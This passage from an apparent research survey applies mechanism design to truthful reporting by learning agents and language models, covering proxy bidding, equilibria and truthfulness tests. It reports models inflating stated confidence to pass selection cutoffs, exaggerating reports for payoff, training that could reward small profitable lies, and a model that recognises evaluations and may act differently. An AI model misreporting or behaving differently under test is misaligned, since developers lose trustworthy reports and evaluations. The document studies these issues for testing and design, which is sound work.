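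The incentive to lie also depends on the proxy's strategy and the auction's rules. If a proxy bids exactly the value it is told, telling it the truth is optimal in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one.

Dube's identity holds the other proxies' behaviour fixed. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies proxies that learn from one another's play. In one of its examples, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 0.5 to make. If both firms report their costs honestly, each firm's program settles on an output of 1/6 and earns about 0.028. If one firm claims a cost of 0.375, its program raises output to 1/4. The firm's profit would fall to 0.021 if the rival's output stayed the same, but the rival's program cuts output to 1/8, and the firm earns 0.031. The firm therefore gains by lying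 to its program, even though the program was already giving the best response to the rival. If both firms misreport, each earns only 0.02 in the resulting equilibrium.

### Limits on what a proxy may do

Companies often put limits on proxies, such as a maximum bid. Dube proves that such a limit cannot have all three of these properties for a given person:

- It *binds*, meaning that an honest description no longer leads to her best action.
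- It keeps honest description optimal.
- It leaves her best action reachable through some description.

The proof assumes that she has a single best action among those she could reach without the limit. If that action is still reachable and honesty is still optimal, an honest description must lead to it, so the limit does not bind.

Suppose a person values an object at 0.6 and a rival's bid is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Her best bid is 0.30, which earns 0.09 on average. Her proxy bids half of whatever value she reports. The table shows three possible limits.

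| Limit on the bid | Bid after an honest report | Profit from honesty | Best profit from any report | Property missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.090 | Binding |
| At most 40% of the reported value | 0.24 | 0.086 | 0.090 | Honesty optimal |
| At most 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.080 | Best action reachable |

Under the 40 per cent rule, which is Dube's example, she can restore her preferred bid by overstating her value by a quarter. But if nobody can report a value above 1, the rule caps bids at 0.4, so a person whose value is above 0.8 cannot reach her best bid even by lying.

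Dube also shows that the gap between an honest person's payoff and her best payoff is the sum of two parts, the amount that the limit puts out of reach and the amount she could recover by lying. In this example, a limit that moves her bid by d lowers her payoff by d² in total. The designer can decide how to split that loss between the two parts but cannot avoid it.

A language model's safety training and filters can be seen as limits of this kind. If they change the model's answer but leave the user's preferred answer reachable, the user has a reason to misdescribe what she wants. But "best" here means best for the user, and a developer who blocks a dangerous answer intends to make it unreachable. The developer then gives up the third property on purpose, and honest description can remain optimal for the user.

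Honest reporting is optimal under any limit on the proxy's actions, as long as the proxy picks the best permitted action for the person it serves. But if a separate rule changes the action after the proxy has chosen it, the person may gain by misreporting in anticipation of the change.

### Estimating the gain

For a small table of types and messages, a developer can compute the gain from lying by trying every report. Dube proves that when there are too many possible types to list, as with a model that takes text prompts, the exact calculation is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. The developer can instead sample types, search for the best misreport for each one, and record the largest gain. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many samples.

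An estimate of the gain from lying applies only to the version of the model that the developer tested. Dube shows that if an update changes no agent's message by more than Δ, the gain rises by at most 2LnΔ, where n is the number of agents and L measures how sensitive payoffs are to messages. With two agents, L = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the increase is at most 0.04. A developer can add up these bounds over successive updates and repeat the test only when the total exceeds a chosen margin. But for a language model, Δ has to cover every possible description, and a sample of prompts may miss the one where the update changed the message most.

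Sampling more types does not help if the search for lies is weak. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines auctions whose rules are neural networks. Researchers train such auctions to leave bidders little to gain from lying, and they measure the gain by adjusting false bids step by step. For one auction design, RegretFormer, the measured gain rose from 0.005 to 0.144 when You and colleagues used another design's search settings. For a second design, a three-hour search found a gain of 0.00015 and a 217-hour search found 0.0052, about 35 times as much.

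To address this, You and colleagues start with lies about one item at a time. With ten items and 1,000 possible bids on each, there are 10^30 combinations but only 10,000 single-item changes. The true gain is at least as large as the gain from the best single-item lie, so a search that finds a smaller gain has failed. They then use the single-item results as starting points for a search over combinations. A developer testing a language model could similarly begin with simple misreports, such as overstating one requirement, before combining them.

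### Language models as bidding proxies

Dube tested 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival bid between 0 and 300. Without telling the models, Dube then applied a cap that cut the part of any bid above 40 by 60 per cent. Dube gave each model 25 different reported values and compared the results of honest and false reports.

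Honest reporting was suboptimal with all 25 models. Seventeen of them bid half the reported value, up to a ceiling of 300, so they gave identical results, with an average gain from lying of 5.79. When a client with a value of 200 reported honestly, these models bid 100, which the cap cut to 64. The client's expected profit was about 29, and overstating the value could raise it by 4.3.

This result follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because the cap determines the gain once a model bids half the reported value. Dube points out that the cap was imposed for the test and is not part of any model's safety training. The experiment does show that most of the models bid well for their clients. It also shows that a small gain can be misleading, since with several weaker models, lying gained less only because their bids were inaccurate.

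In one variation, Dube let five models choose from a list of permitted bids. Four chose the best one, which removed their clients' incentive to lie. GPT-4o chose a bid that was too high, and its client could gain 9.4 by lying. In another variation, Dube told the models the formula for the cap, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 corrected for it properly. The other three overcorrected, which left their clients with more to gain from lying than before. A developer who wants a model to take a limit into account should therefore check that it can do the necessary calculation.

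### How large a gain matters

A small gain for each agent can mean a large loss for the designer. In the auction where both bidders bid 0.7 of their values, a bidder who lies while the other is truthful gains only 0.019 on average across all values. If both lie optimally, their bids fall to half their values and the seller's expected revenue falls 29 per cent, from 0.467 to 0.333. The object still goes to the bidder who values it more, so a designer who cares only about who gets the object loses nothing.

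Balseiro and colleagues study how much extra revenue a seller could earn from a single buyer who tolerates a loss of up to e. They assume that the buyer chooses whichever option the seller prefers among those within e of the buyer's best. When revenue varies smoothly around the best price, the extra revenue is proportional to e^(2/3) for small e. Reducing e by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces the extra revenue by only a factor of 100.

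They also review a method, often attributed to Noam Nisan, for making an approximately truthful mechanism exactly truthful. The seller treats the mechanism as a menu, where each entry gives a chance of receiving the object and a payment. Suppose the largest payment is 1, a buyer can gain at most e = 0.0001 by misreporting, and the seller takes 1 per cent off every payment. The discount is larger on expensive entries, so it discourages the buyer from switching to cheaper ones. The buyer now won't switch to an entry that is more than 0.01 cheaper. The seller then assigns each type of buyer its favourite entry, which makes honesty exactly optimal and loses the seller at most about 0.02 in total. A developer who controls a model's reward could use the same method if the model's possible outcomes are few enough to list.

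People may ignore a gain that is too small to be worth the trouble. Training has no such threshold, but a small gain takes many auctions to distinguish from chance. For the bidder with value 0.6, the best lie gains an average of 0.021 per auction, and profit varies by much more than that between auctions. It takes about 280 auctions with each report before the difference in average profit is twice its standard error. With similar randomness, a gain one tenth as large would take about 28,000 auctions with each report. Long training runs can therefore teach a model to exploit gains that a person would not notice.

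### Whether a learned reporter would find the lie

In the 0.7 auction, profit rises steadily as the report falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and a report of 0.55 already captures half the gain. A model that tries slightly different reports will therefore move towards the most profitable lie. When only a precise combination of false statements is profitable, trying small changes won't lead the model to it in this way.

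Economists have a test for profitable lies that an agent can easily spot. *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* (2022) describes this test, from Troyan and Morrill, which compares the best case under a lie with the best case under the truth, and the worst case with the worst case. According to *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022), these are the lies that an agent can recognise if it knows which outcomes each report could lead to but cannot work out the conditions under which each outcome will occur.

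By this test, the lie in the 0.7 auction is obvious. The worst case is losing, whatever the bidder reports, but reporting 0.43 instead of the truth raises the best-case profit from 0.18 to 0.30. If the designer instead bids half the reported value, the same lie is still obvious, because it raises the best-case profit from 0.30 to 0.39, but it lowers the average profit from 0.18 to 0.165. An agent that compares only best and worst cases could therefore lie even when honesty is its best choice.

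Language models make both kinds of error. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank schools or employers on someone's behalf. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to those who rank a school first, ranking a safe choice above a favourite can lead to a better match. The models often did this and often benefited. Under a more complicated procedure called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, they often got worse matches by lying, even in markets where a different lie would have helped. Gemini also misreported fairly often under top trading cycles, where no lie can help. All the agents knew one another's preferences, which made profitable lies easier to find than usual.

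Models can misreport without training when it is obvious which way to lie. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents had to restate their confidence in an answer they had already given. When the designer selected agents by stated confidence, the agents raised theirs by an average of 0.218 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with a neutral request. A matched quadratic score reduced the increase to 0.070, but about half of the eligible agents still raised their reports enough to pass the cutoff.

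A model may also be able to work out a strategic report without using it. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and told them that they would benefit if a reader's estimate was too high by a fixed amount. In theory, such an adviser can credibly reveal only a range that contains the number. The models usually stated the number plus the fixed amount. This is the best report to a reader who takes it literally, but it gains nothing from a reader who has learned to subtract the exaggeration. When told how many ranges to use, the reasoning models gave a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, while the other models almost never did. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made little difference, so their failure to use ranges unprompted reflects inclination as well as ability.

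A model can fail to learn a profitable strategy if it rarely tries it during training. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices against a rival that kept undercutting them. A costly price war would have deterred the rival and been profitable in the end, but no model learned to start one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models learned the strategy, but in three of four runs they used it only in situations like those where it had been forced. A model's honesty in ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that lying is unprofitable, because the model may never have tried a profitable lie.

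## Checking whether training reaches the truthful equilibrium

Training can end in an equilibrium where the models don't tell the truth, even though none could do better by changing only its own reports. The revelation principle guarantees only that truthful reporting is one equilibrium, and the designer may do worse in others. A single model that earns a strictly proper score doesn't have this problem, because it has only one best report. The problem arises when models' rewards depend on one another's reports. In Della Penna's example, six agents that all reverse their reports earn as much as six honest ones.

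### Two equilibria in one mechanism

Whitmeyer gives an example with two agents. Each has a type of 0 or 1, with equal chances and independently of the other. The designer asks both for their types, and the outcome is simply the pair of reports. An agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies. The designer's payoffs are as follows:

| | Agent 2 tells the truth | Agent 2 lies |
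|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 tells the truth | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 1 lies | 1 | 2 |

Each agent wants to do what the other does, so both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. In a third equilibrium, each agent lies half the time, and the designer's expected payoff is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The mechanism is incentive compatible, but the designer's expected payoff is 4 only if the agents settle on the truthful equilibrium.

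Whitmeyer does not model training, but the effect of simple gradient ascent can be derived from the payoffs. If the other model is truthful with probability q, telling the truth earns 2q − 1 more than lying. Training therefore pushes a model towards the truth only when the other model is truthful more than half the time. With equal learning rates, both models become truthful if their initial rates of truth-telling add up to more than 100 per cent, and both end up lying if the total is lower. Under the same rewards, models that start at 80 and 30 per cent become truthful, while models that start at 60 and 30 per cent end up lying.

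### An extra message that rules out lying

The designer can remove the bad equilibria by allowing each agent to send a third message, C. Whitmeyer sets an agent's payoffs like this:

| Agent's own message | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

C is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so neither agent lies. Once neither lies, telling the truth is better than C. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to tell the truth, and the designer gets 4. Neither agent sends C in equilibrium, but its availability makes a shared lie unstable. In training, C would have this effect only if the models tried it often enough to learn that it is better than lying. That may not happen, since the pricing models in the previous section never learned to start a price war on their own.

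No direct mechanism can do the same. To get 4 for every pair of types, the designer needs an outcome that matches the types exactly. There are four pairs of types, and a direct mechanism has only four pairs of reports, so each pair of reports must lead to one of the four matching outcomes, and none is left for an outcome involving C. This is the original mechanism apart from the names of the reports, so it has all the same equilibria. A direct mechanism that gets close to 4 also has equilibria with payoffs close to the bad ones.

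Whitmeyer uses this construction to prove a converse to the revelation principle. Suppose a designer values each mechanism based on the set of payoffs she could get in its equilibria, and this value always lies between the worst and best payoffs and changes continuously with them. If truthful direct mechanisms are as good as all others in every environment, then she must always value a mechanism by its best equilibrium. For example, a designer who averages the best and worst payoffs values the original mechanism at 3 and the one with the extra message at 4. The result holds even if types are independent and each agent cares only about the outcome and its own type, although the example then needs different payoffs.

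A developer has little basis for expecting training to reach the truthful equilibrium when the starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches. The developer can check for this dependence by training from several starting points with the same rewards, including one where the models begin by lying together.

### Removing bad equilibria with payments

If the designer can pay and charge the agents freely, an extra message may be unnecessary. For example, suppose two software teams each need a file format, A or B. Each team is equally likely to prefer either format and gains 1 from using the one it prefers. It also gains 3 if both teams use the same format and loses 3 if they don't. The designer gives each team the format it asks for.

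If the other team is honest, it is equally likely to ask for A or B. The gain and loss of 3 then cancel on average, so honesty is better by 1. But if the other team always asks for A, a team that prefers B gets 3 by asking for A and 1 − 3 = −2 by asking for B, so it lies. Both teams always asking for A is therefore also an equilibrium.

The designer can prevent this by charging one team 6 when the two requests match and paying it 6 when they differ. These payments average zero if the other team is honest, so honesty remains optimal. But now that team wants the requests to differ, while the other wants them to match. If the team that wants to match always asked for A, the other would always ask for B, and the first would then switch to B. The only equilibrium left is for both to be honest.

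Whitmeyer's general method also uses payments that average zero when the others are truthful, and makes them as large as necessary. It produces a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful. This mechanism gives the designer a payoff as close as she likes to what she could get in any equilibrium of any other mechanism. The proof requires independent types, agents who care only about the outcome, their own type and money, and a designer who knows how likely each type is. Large payments are feasible when they are only numbers in a training reward.

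The method does not work for the first example because an agent's payoff there depends on whether the other has lied. Two agents who always lie report 0 and 1 exactly as often as two honest agents, so payments based only on the reports have the same average in both cases. Any such payments that keep honesty an equilibrium also keep the shared lie an equilibrium. The developer would need outside evidence, such as later checks on some of the true types.

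### When the designer does not know the distribution

The payments to the software teams averaged zero only because each team was equally likely to prefer A or B, so the designer had to know those probabilities. The simulation argument often depends on the same kind of knowledge. In the first-price auction with two bidders, halving was right because values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose high values are more common, so a rival's value is below x with probability x². Bidders who know this bid two thirds of their values in equilibrium. If the designer keeps halving reports, bidders can profit by lying, as they could when a third bidder joined the original auction.

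The ordinary auction needs no change, because the bidders adjust to the distribution themselves. Likewise, Hartline (2026) explains in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that eBay uses the same rules for every kind of item, and sellers who know their own markets choose the prices or auctions. If eBay simulated the sellers' choices, it would have to know every market.

Whitmeyer works out when one truthful direct mechanism can serve for several possible distributions. The condition is *common interim beliefs*, which means each type of each agent has the same beliefs about the other agents' types under every distribution the designer considers possible. If two or more agents have private information, this can hold only when the designer considers a single distribution. In the two-agent case, if two distributions satisfy the condition, the ratio between the probabilities they give to a pair of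 types can depend only on the first agent's type and, by the same reasoning, only on the second agent's type. The ratio must therefore be the same for every pair, and since each distribution adds up to 1, the two are identical.

A lone model reporting to its developer meets the condition because there are no other agents for it to have beliefs about. But if a second model knows more about the distribution than the developer does, the developer can do worse by asking only for types. Suppose the developer must give a worker model one of two tools. The developer and an adviser model each get 10 if the tool suits the job and 0 if it doesn't. The worker knows which tool the job needs but always prefers the first. The first tool suits 80 per cent of jobs in one market and 20 per cent in another, and only the adviser and the worker know which market they are in.

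If the adviser chooses the tool, the developer expects a payoff of 8 in either market. A truthful mechanism that asks about the job cannot use the worker's answer, because the worker would always give whichever answer leads to the first tool. If the developer always supplies that tool, the expected payoff is 8 in one market and 2 in the other. Choosing a tool at random gives 5 in both. Whitmeyer uses an example of this form to show that the revelation principle holds in general only if the designer is also optimistic about which distribution is the true one.

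The revelation principle holds again if agents report the distribution along with their types, although the designer must still assume that agents play the best equilibrium. In the full sense of "type", the adviser's type already included its knowledge of the market.

### How much truthful mechanisms can lose

*An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* (Feng and Hartline, 2018) regards mechanisms that ask agents for their beliefs about one another as fragile and impractical. It compares ordinary indirect mechanisms with truthful ones that ask only for each agent's own value. A designer who doesn't know the distribution judges a mechanism by the share of the best possible result it guarantees under every distribution in some class. The *revelation gap* is the factor by which the best indirect mechanism beats the best truthful direct one on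 this measure. Hartline's 2026 review expresses the same comparison as the share of the guarantee lost, so a factor of 2 becomes a loss of one half.

Feng and Hartline study an auction where all bidders have the same limited budget and the designer wants to give the object to whoever values it most. In the *all-pay auction*, the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays their bid. Under a regularity condition on the distribution of bidders' values, its equilibrium gives the best result any mechanism can achieve with these budgets, even though the designer knows nothing about the distribution. Feng and Hartline prove that the best truthful mechanism falls short by a factor of between 1.013 and about 2.72, which means it loses at least about 1 per cent and at most about 63 per cent.

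*Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021) found a clearer loss in revenue. A seller faces one buyer and knows one sample, a past value drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's value. The buyer knows the distribution and her own value, but not the sample. In one of the paper's mechanisms, she must accept or reject a price of 0.824 times the sample without seeing the price.

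Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The buyer expects a price of 0.824 × 0.5 = 0.412, so she accepts if her value is above that. The seller's expected revenue is 0.412 × 0.588 = 0.242, close to the 0.25 that a seller who knew the distribution could earn. If the buyer sees the price first, the mechanism becomes truthful, but expected revenue falls to 0.186. Hiding the price raises revenue because the buyer must then rely on the average value, which she knows and the seller does not.

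For distributions without heavy tails (those with a *monotone hazard rate*), the hidden-price mechanism guarantees at least 77 per cent of the best revenue, while no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than about 65 per cent. By the bounds in Hartline's review, the revelation gap is between about 1.19 and 1.45.

When a buyer and a seller bargain over one object, the gap between non-truthful and truthful mechanisms is unlimited. In the *random proposer* mechanism, a coin toss decides which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This guarantees at least half of the gains from trade that the best mechanism for the actual distribution would achieve. Hartline shows that no truthful mechanism can guarantee any share of those gains without a subsidy. Such a mechanism has to be truthful under every distribution, including those in which the two traders are certain of each other's values.

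Suppose such a mechanism completed every worthwhile trade with probability at least one half, and exactly one half when the object is worth 0 to the seller and 100 to the buyer. If the buyer claimed a value just above 0, she would still trade at least half the time and pay almost nothing, because the mechanism cannot make a buyer with that value worse off than if she stayed away. Reporting honestly must therefore earn her at least 50. Similarly, the seller could claim a value just below 100, so reporting honestly must earn the seller at least 50 too. But a trade worth 100 that happens half the time creates only 50 to share. The same contradiction arises for any probability above zero.

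All these indirect mechanisms rely on agents who know the distribution, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, and a language model may lack that knowledge. If the buyer in the hidden-price example wrongly thinks the average value is 0.7, she accepts only when her own value is above 0.577. The seller's expected revenue then falls to 0.174, which is less than the truthful version earns. A developer should therefore test how accurately a model estimates the distribution before replacing a truthful mechanism with one that depends on that estimate.

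### Designers who learn from the reports

A designer who runs a mechanism for long enough can learn about the distribution from the messages. Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, ask which mechanisms the designer would keep after learning this. They call a mechanism *stable* if it is optimal under some distribution that fits the messages it generates. An earlier version of the paper called such mechanisms "self-confirming".

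The standard revelation principle doesn't help with this question because it preserves outcomes but not information. A shop with a fixed price learns only what share of customers buys. If it asked customers for their exact values and applied the same price, sales would be the same, but the shop would learn the whole distribution of values and might want to change the price. Feng and Liu prove a *fictitious revelation principle* that preserves both outcomes and information. It represents each mechanism as a truthful direct mechanism with a filter that blurs the reports before the designer learns from them.

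Suppose 70 per cent of customers would pay about 10 and the other 30 per cent about 50. A price of 50 would earn the shop an average of 15 per customer, while a price of 10 sells to everyone and earns 10. But a shop charging 10 can't tell from its sales that anyone would pay more, and if it tries 12, it loses most of its customers and earns only 3.6. Feng and Liu prove that a fixed price remains stable under small leaks of information about the true distribution exactly when it is a local maximum of revenue, as 10 is here, so if revenue has a single peak, only the best price is stable.

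A developer who asks models only whether they can do tasks above a certain difficulty learns what share can, but not how far their abilities exceed that level. The developer may also learn less than Feng and Liu's designer, who can infer agents' types from their messages because the designer knows their strategies. A learned model's reports may change because its strategy has changed, even if its type has not.

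### Learning algorithms in truthful auctions

Another line of research studies agents that are still learning rather than already in equilibrium. Most of it assumes the agents use *no-regret* algorithms. The average amount per round by which such an algorithm falls short of the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over many rounds. Many of these algorithms are also *mean-based*, which means they almost never make a choice that would have earned much less so far than another. One example is *multiplicative weights*, where the probability of a choice grows exponentially with what it would have earned so far.

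Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, had two multiplicative-weights agents bid against each other in millions of second-price auctions, for users whose values stayed fixed at 1 and 0.5. The average price was about 0.27, while truthful bidding would give 0.5. The agent with the higher value soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time. The other agent then lost every auction no matter what it bid, so all its bids earned the same and it had no reason to move up to 0.5. Its bids stayed spread out between 0 and 0.5, and the winner paid the losing bid in each auction.

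This gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. A user with a value of 0.4 who reports honestly always loses to a rival with a value of 0.5. If the user claims a value of 1, the agent always wins and pays about 0.27 on average, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. In a first-price auction, if the bids of mean-based agents settle, the higher-value user wins and pays about the lower value, so users have no lasting reason to lie to their agents. These results are reversed for a proxy that simply bids the value it receives. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) adds that if learning agents can pay one another, they may drive the second-price auctioneer's revenue to zero.

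*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) extends the second-price result to deterministic truthful auctions in general. The agents again use multiplicative weights and have fixed values, but their learning rates can differ. If the winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up, the runner-up keeps bidding below its value however long the auctions continue. If the runner-up learns strictly faster, it reaches truthful bidding in many auctions, including the second-price auction.

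Their remedy is a randomised auction in which the truth is strictly better than every other bid. For example, an auctioneer could occasionally ignore the rival, draw a price at random between 0 and 1, and sell to a bidder who has bid more than that price. A bidder with value v who bids b then expects

vb − b²/2.

This payoff is highest at b = v, and a bid that is off by d reduces it by d²/2, half the loss under the quadratic score. Even a bidder who would never win the ordinary auction can now learn from its payoffs. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based no-regret agents approach truthful bidding in any such auction, and that the auctioneer can turn any truthful auction into one with a negligible change.

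The randomised auction loses some revenue because it sometimes sells to the wrong bidder. If the auctioneer must use the same rules for all T rounds, the total loss compared with truthful second-price bidding grows roughly as T^(3/4). If she instead starts with an auction built for fast learning and switches to a second-price auction at a time fixed in advance, the loss grows only as the square root of T. Over a million rounds, the losses would be about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. A developer could similarly use strict incentives early in training and more efficient rules later.

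The extra randomness matters most when the same agent always wins. Aggarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which each bidder's value changed every round and mean-based learners reached truthful bidding in second-price auctions. A model trained on varied tasks and opponents is more likely to learn truthful reporting than one that always competes in the same role.

### When the rules change during learning

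A learner can also go wrong when the designer changes the rules over time. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who exploits a mean-based buyer by doing this. The buyer's value changes at random from round to round. On average it is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer learns separately for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

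The seller instead gives the object away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 for the rest. The buyer can only take it or leave it:

- With value 1, the buyer never loses by taking it, so it takes the object throughout.
- With value 1/2, it gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. Taking the object stays ahead in total until the very end, so the buyer keeps doing it.
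- With value 1/4, it gains 1/4 each time in the first half and then loses 3/4 each time. Taking the object falls behind after round 800, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always takes the object, and 200 in the last 400 rounds, when it takes the object half the time, for a total of 400. With more options, the seller can collect almost all of the objects' expected value of 600. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to several mean-based buyers. A buyer that never bids above its value is harder to exploit, but in the same example the seller can still get 350 by lowering the minimum bid over time.

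The buyer with value 1/2 ends with zero profit, and no single fixed choice would have done better. But if it had pretended its value was 1/4, it would have stopped at round 800 and made an average profit of 1/6 per round. When the rules change over time, low regret against fixed choices therefore doesn't establish the inequality that the simulation argument needs.

Braverman and colleagues construct a better algorithm that also has no regret relative to acting as if its value were lower. A seller facing this buyer cannot earn appreciably more than the best fixed price would bring. They point out that having no regret relative to another type's behaviour is much like having no incentive to report that type, so the buyer's results satisfy the same constraints as those of a truthful auction.

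*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies agents without private information. It compares a designer's payoff with U*, the best she could get from an agent that always responds optimally to rules she has committed to. Against any no-regret learner, she can get at least U* minus roughly the square root of the learner's average regret. If that regret is 0.01, she might fall about 0.1 short of U*, ignoring constants.

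Whether the designer can get more than U* depends on which kind of regret the learner keeps low. A *no-swap-regret* learner could not have gained by consistently replacing one of its choices with another, for instance by staying out whenever it chose to buy. Against such a learner, the designer can exceed U* only by an amount proportional to the average regret. Against a mean-based learner, she can sometimes do much better by changing what her signals mean halfway through. Lin and Chen note that the limit for no-swap-regret learners can fail when the agent has private information, as a model whose reports matter always does.

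A designer can also use payments to learn what an agent wants. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the designer pays an agent for each action and adjusts the payments to keep the agent's total reward as low as possible. The payments eventually cancel the agent's own preferences, so their average shows how much more the agent values one action than another. Raising a payment until the agent switches would not work, because a learner's current choice also depends on earlier payments. The method works for any no-regret algorithm, and the designer can then steer several agents towards an equilibrium of her choice. If it worked for language models, a developer could use it to estimate how much a model values permission to act, and then set the charge for permission that makes confidence reports honest.

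### What carries over to language models

These theorems describe algorithms that choose from a list of options and learn from the payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues include a form of gradient ascent, but it adjusts the probabilities of the options directly, and the payoff is a linear function of those probabilities. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights, and the model's probabilities depend on those weights in a much more complicated way. Nobody has shown that this process is no-regret or mean-based, so a figure such as the average price of 0.27 is not a prediction for language models.

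Some of the reasoning does not depend on the algorithm. The equilibria depend only on the rewards, so a shared lie that is an equilibrium for simple agents is also one for language models with the same rewards and choices. Similarly, if every report earns the same reward, reinforcement learning does not favor any of them. A model that always loses a truthful auction will therefore not learn to bid its value. If it already bids truthfully when training begins, the auction's rewards will not change that, but even a slight reward from elsewhere could.

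The distinction between fixed choices and other types' behaviour also applies here. Developers often change the reward during training, for example by updating the model that grades the answers. A test that compares the trained model only with one that always gives the same report could then miss a profitable deviation. The developer should also compare the trained model with one that behaves throughout as a weaker or less confident model would.

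The exploitation of mean-based buyers is only an analogy for language models. Such a buyer keeps paying too much because it compares totals from the whole history. A language model has no such totals, but training could have a similar effect for another reason. After hundreds of free rounds, a model might accept the object 99.9 per cent of the time, so training would have few chances to reinforce declining once the price went up. How long the model went on overpaying would depend on the training method and on how much randomness the developer kept in its choices.

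Two other differences could make a language model more or less honest. The buyer in Braverman and colleagues' model learns separately for each value, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all its types, so honesty or lying learned in one case can spread to others. Also, most language models' weights stop changing at deployment. A deployed model can still adapt to what it reads in a conversation, but the theorems about learning would apply only if that adaptation met their conditions, and a developer would have to show that separately.

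## Testing for truthfulness and choosing between one report and several steps

No theorem guarantees that training leads a language model to report truthfully, so a developer who wants to rely on a model's reports has to test them. The best first test is a task where the developer knows the model's private information and can prove that the model does best by reporting it truthfully. In a second-price auction, for example, the developer can tell the model that an object is worth $40 to it and ask for a bid. Bidding $40 is optimal whatever the rivals do, so any other bid is a mistake rather than a profitable lie.

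### Designing the test

The developer should measure how often the model misreports, by how much and in which direction, because an average can hide all of this. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Llama 3.1 8B almost never bid its true value, yet its average bid was 0.93 too low because its overbids and underbids nearly cancelled out.

The tests should also vary the stakes. Suppose the model faces two honest rivals whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $50. Bidding $5 too low costs it 37 cents on average if its own value is $40, but only 7 cents if its value is $10, because a bidder with a low value rarely wins. A misreport at $10 may show only that the model had little reason to take care. The developer also needs tasks where lying earns the model a known amount, to find out how large the gain must be before the model stops telling the truth.

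Each task should come in several wordings, and some should be unfamiliar. The second-price auction is textbook material, so a model may recall the right answer without working it out. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) addressed a similar problem in human subjects by introducing a "plus-X" auction. The highest bidder wins only if her bid exceeds the second-highest by more than a random amount X, and she pays the second-highest bid plus X. Bidding one's value is still optimal, but the subjects would not have seen the auction before.

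The software that scores the answers also needs checking. In the first run with Llama 4 Scout, the model appeared less truthful than it was because the software took the first number in each response as the bid, and that number was sometimes the label of a step in the model's reasoning.

### What a pass leaves open

If a model makes no misreports in n independent attempts, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its true misreport rate is below about 3/n. Llama 4 Scout's thirty perfect bids therefore rule out only rates above about 10 per cent. Thirty repeats of one prompt are not really independent, so the evidence is weaker than that.

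Passing such a task shows that the model reports truthfully when truthfulness is rewarded and the information is in the prompt. Reporting a belief or an ability encoded in the weights is much harder than copying a value of $40 from a prompt, even for a model with no reason to lie.

The model may also suspect that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did in Apollo Research's evaluation, and behave differently as a result. A developer can compare how often the model misreports when it voices suspicion and when it doesn't, and can hide test questions among ordinary work. Neither check is conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so passing is weaker evidence of truthfulness than failing is of misreporting.

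### Why a rising price is easier than a sealed bid

Even when honesty is optimal, an agent has to recognise that it is. Hoshino and colleagues point out that participants do not necessarily recognise, trust or follow a dominant strategy.

An auctioneer can run the second-price auction as an *ascending clock*. The price rises from zero, and each bidder either stays in or leaves for good. The last bidder remaining buys at the price where her final rival left. A bidder who stays in until the price reaches her value gets the same result as if she had submitted that value as a sealed bid. But people play the two versions differently. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, describes a 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in which the final price equalled the second-highest value in 76 per cent of clock auctions and at most 20 per cent of sealed ones.

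Li's 2017 paper explains the difference with a stricter kind of dominance. Ordinary dominance compares the truth with a lie while holding the others' behaviour fixed:

u(t, truth, others) ≥ u(t, lie, others) for every behaviour of the others.

A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any deviation, starting from the point where the two first differ:

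lowest u(t, truth, others) ≥ highest u(t, lie, others′),

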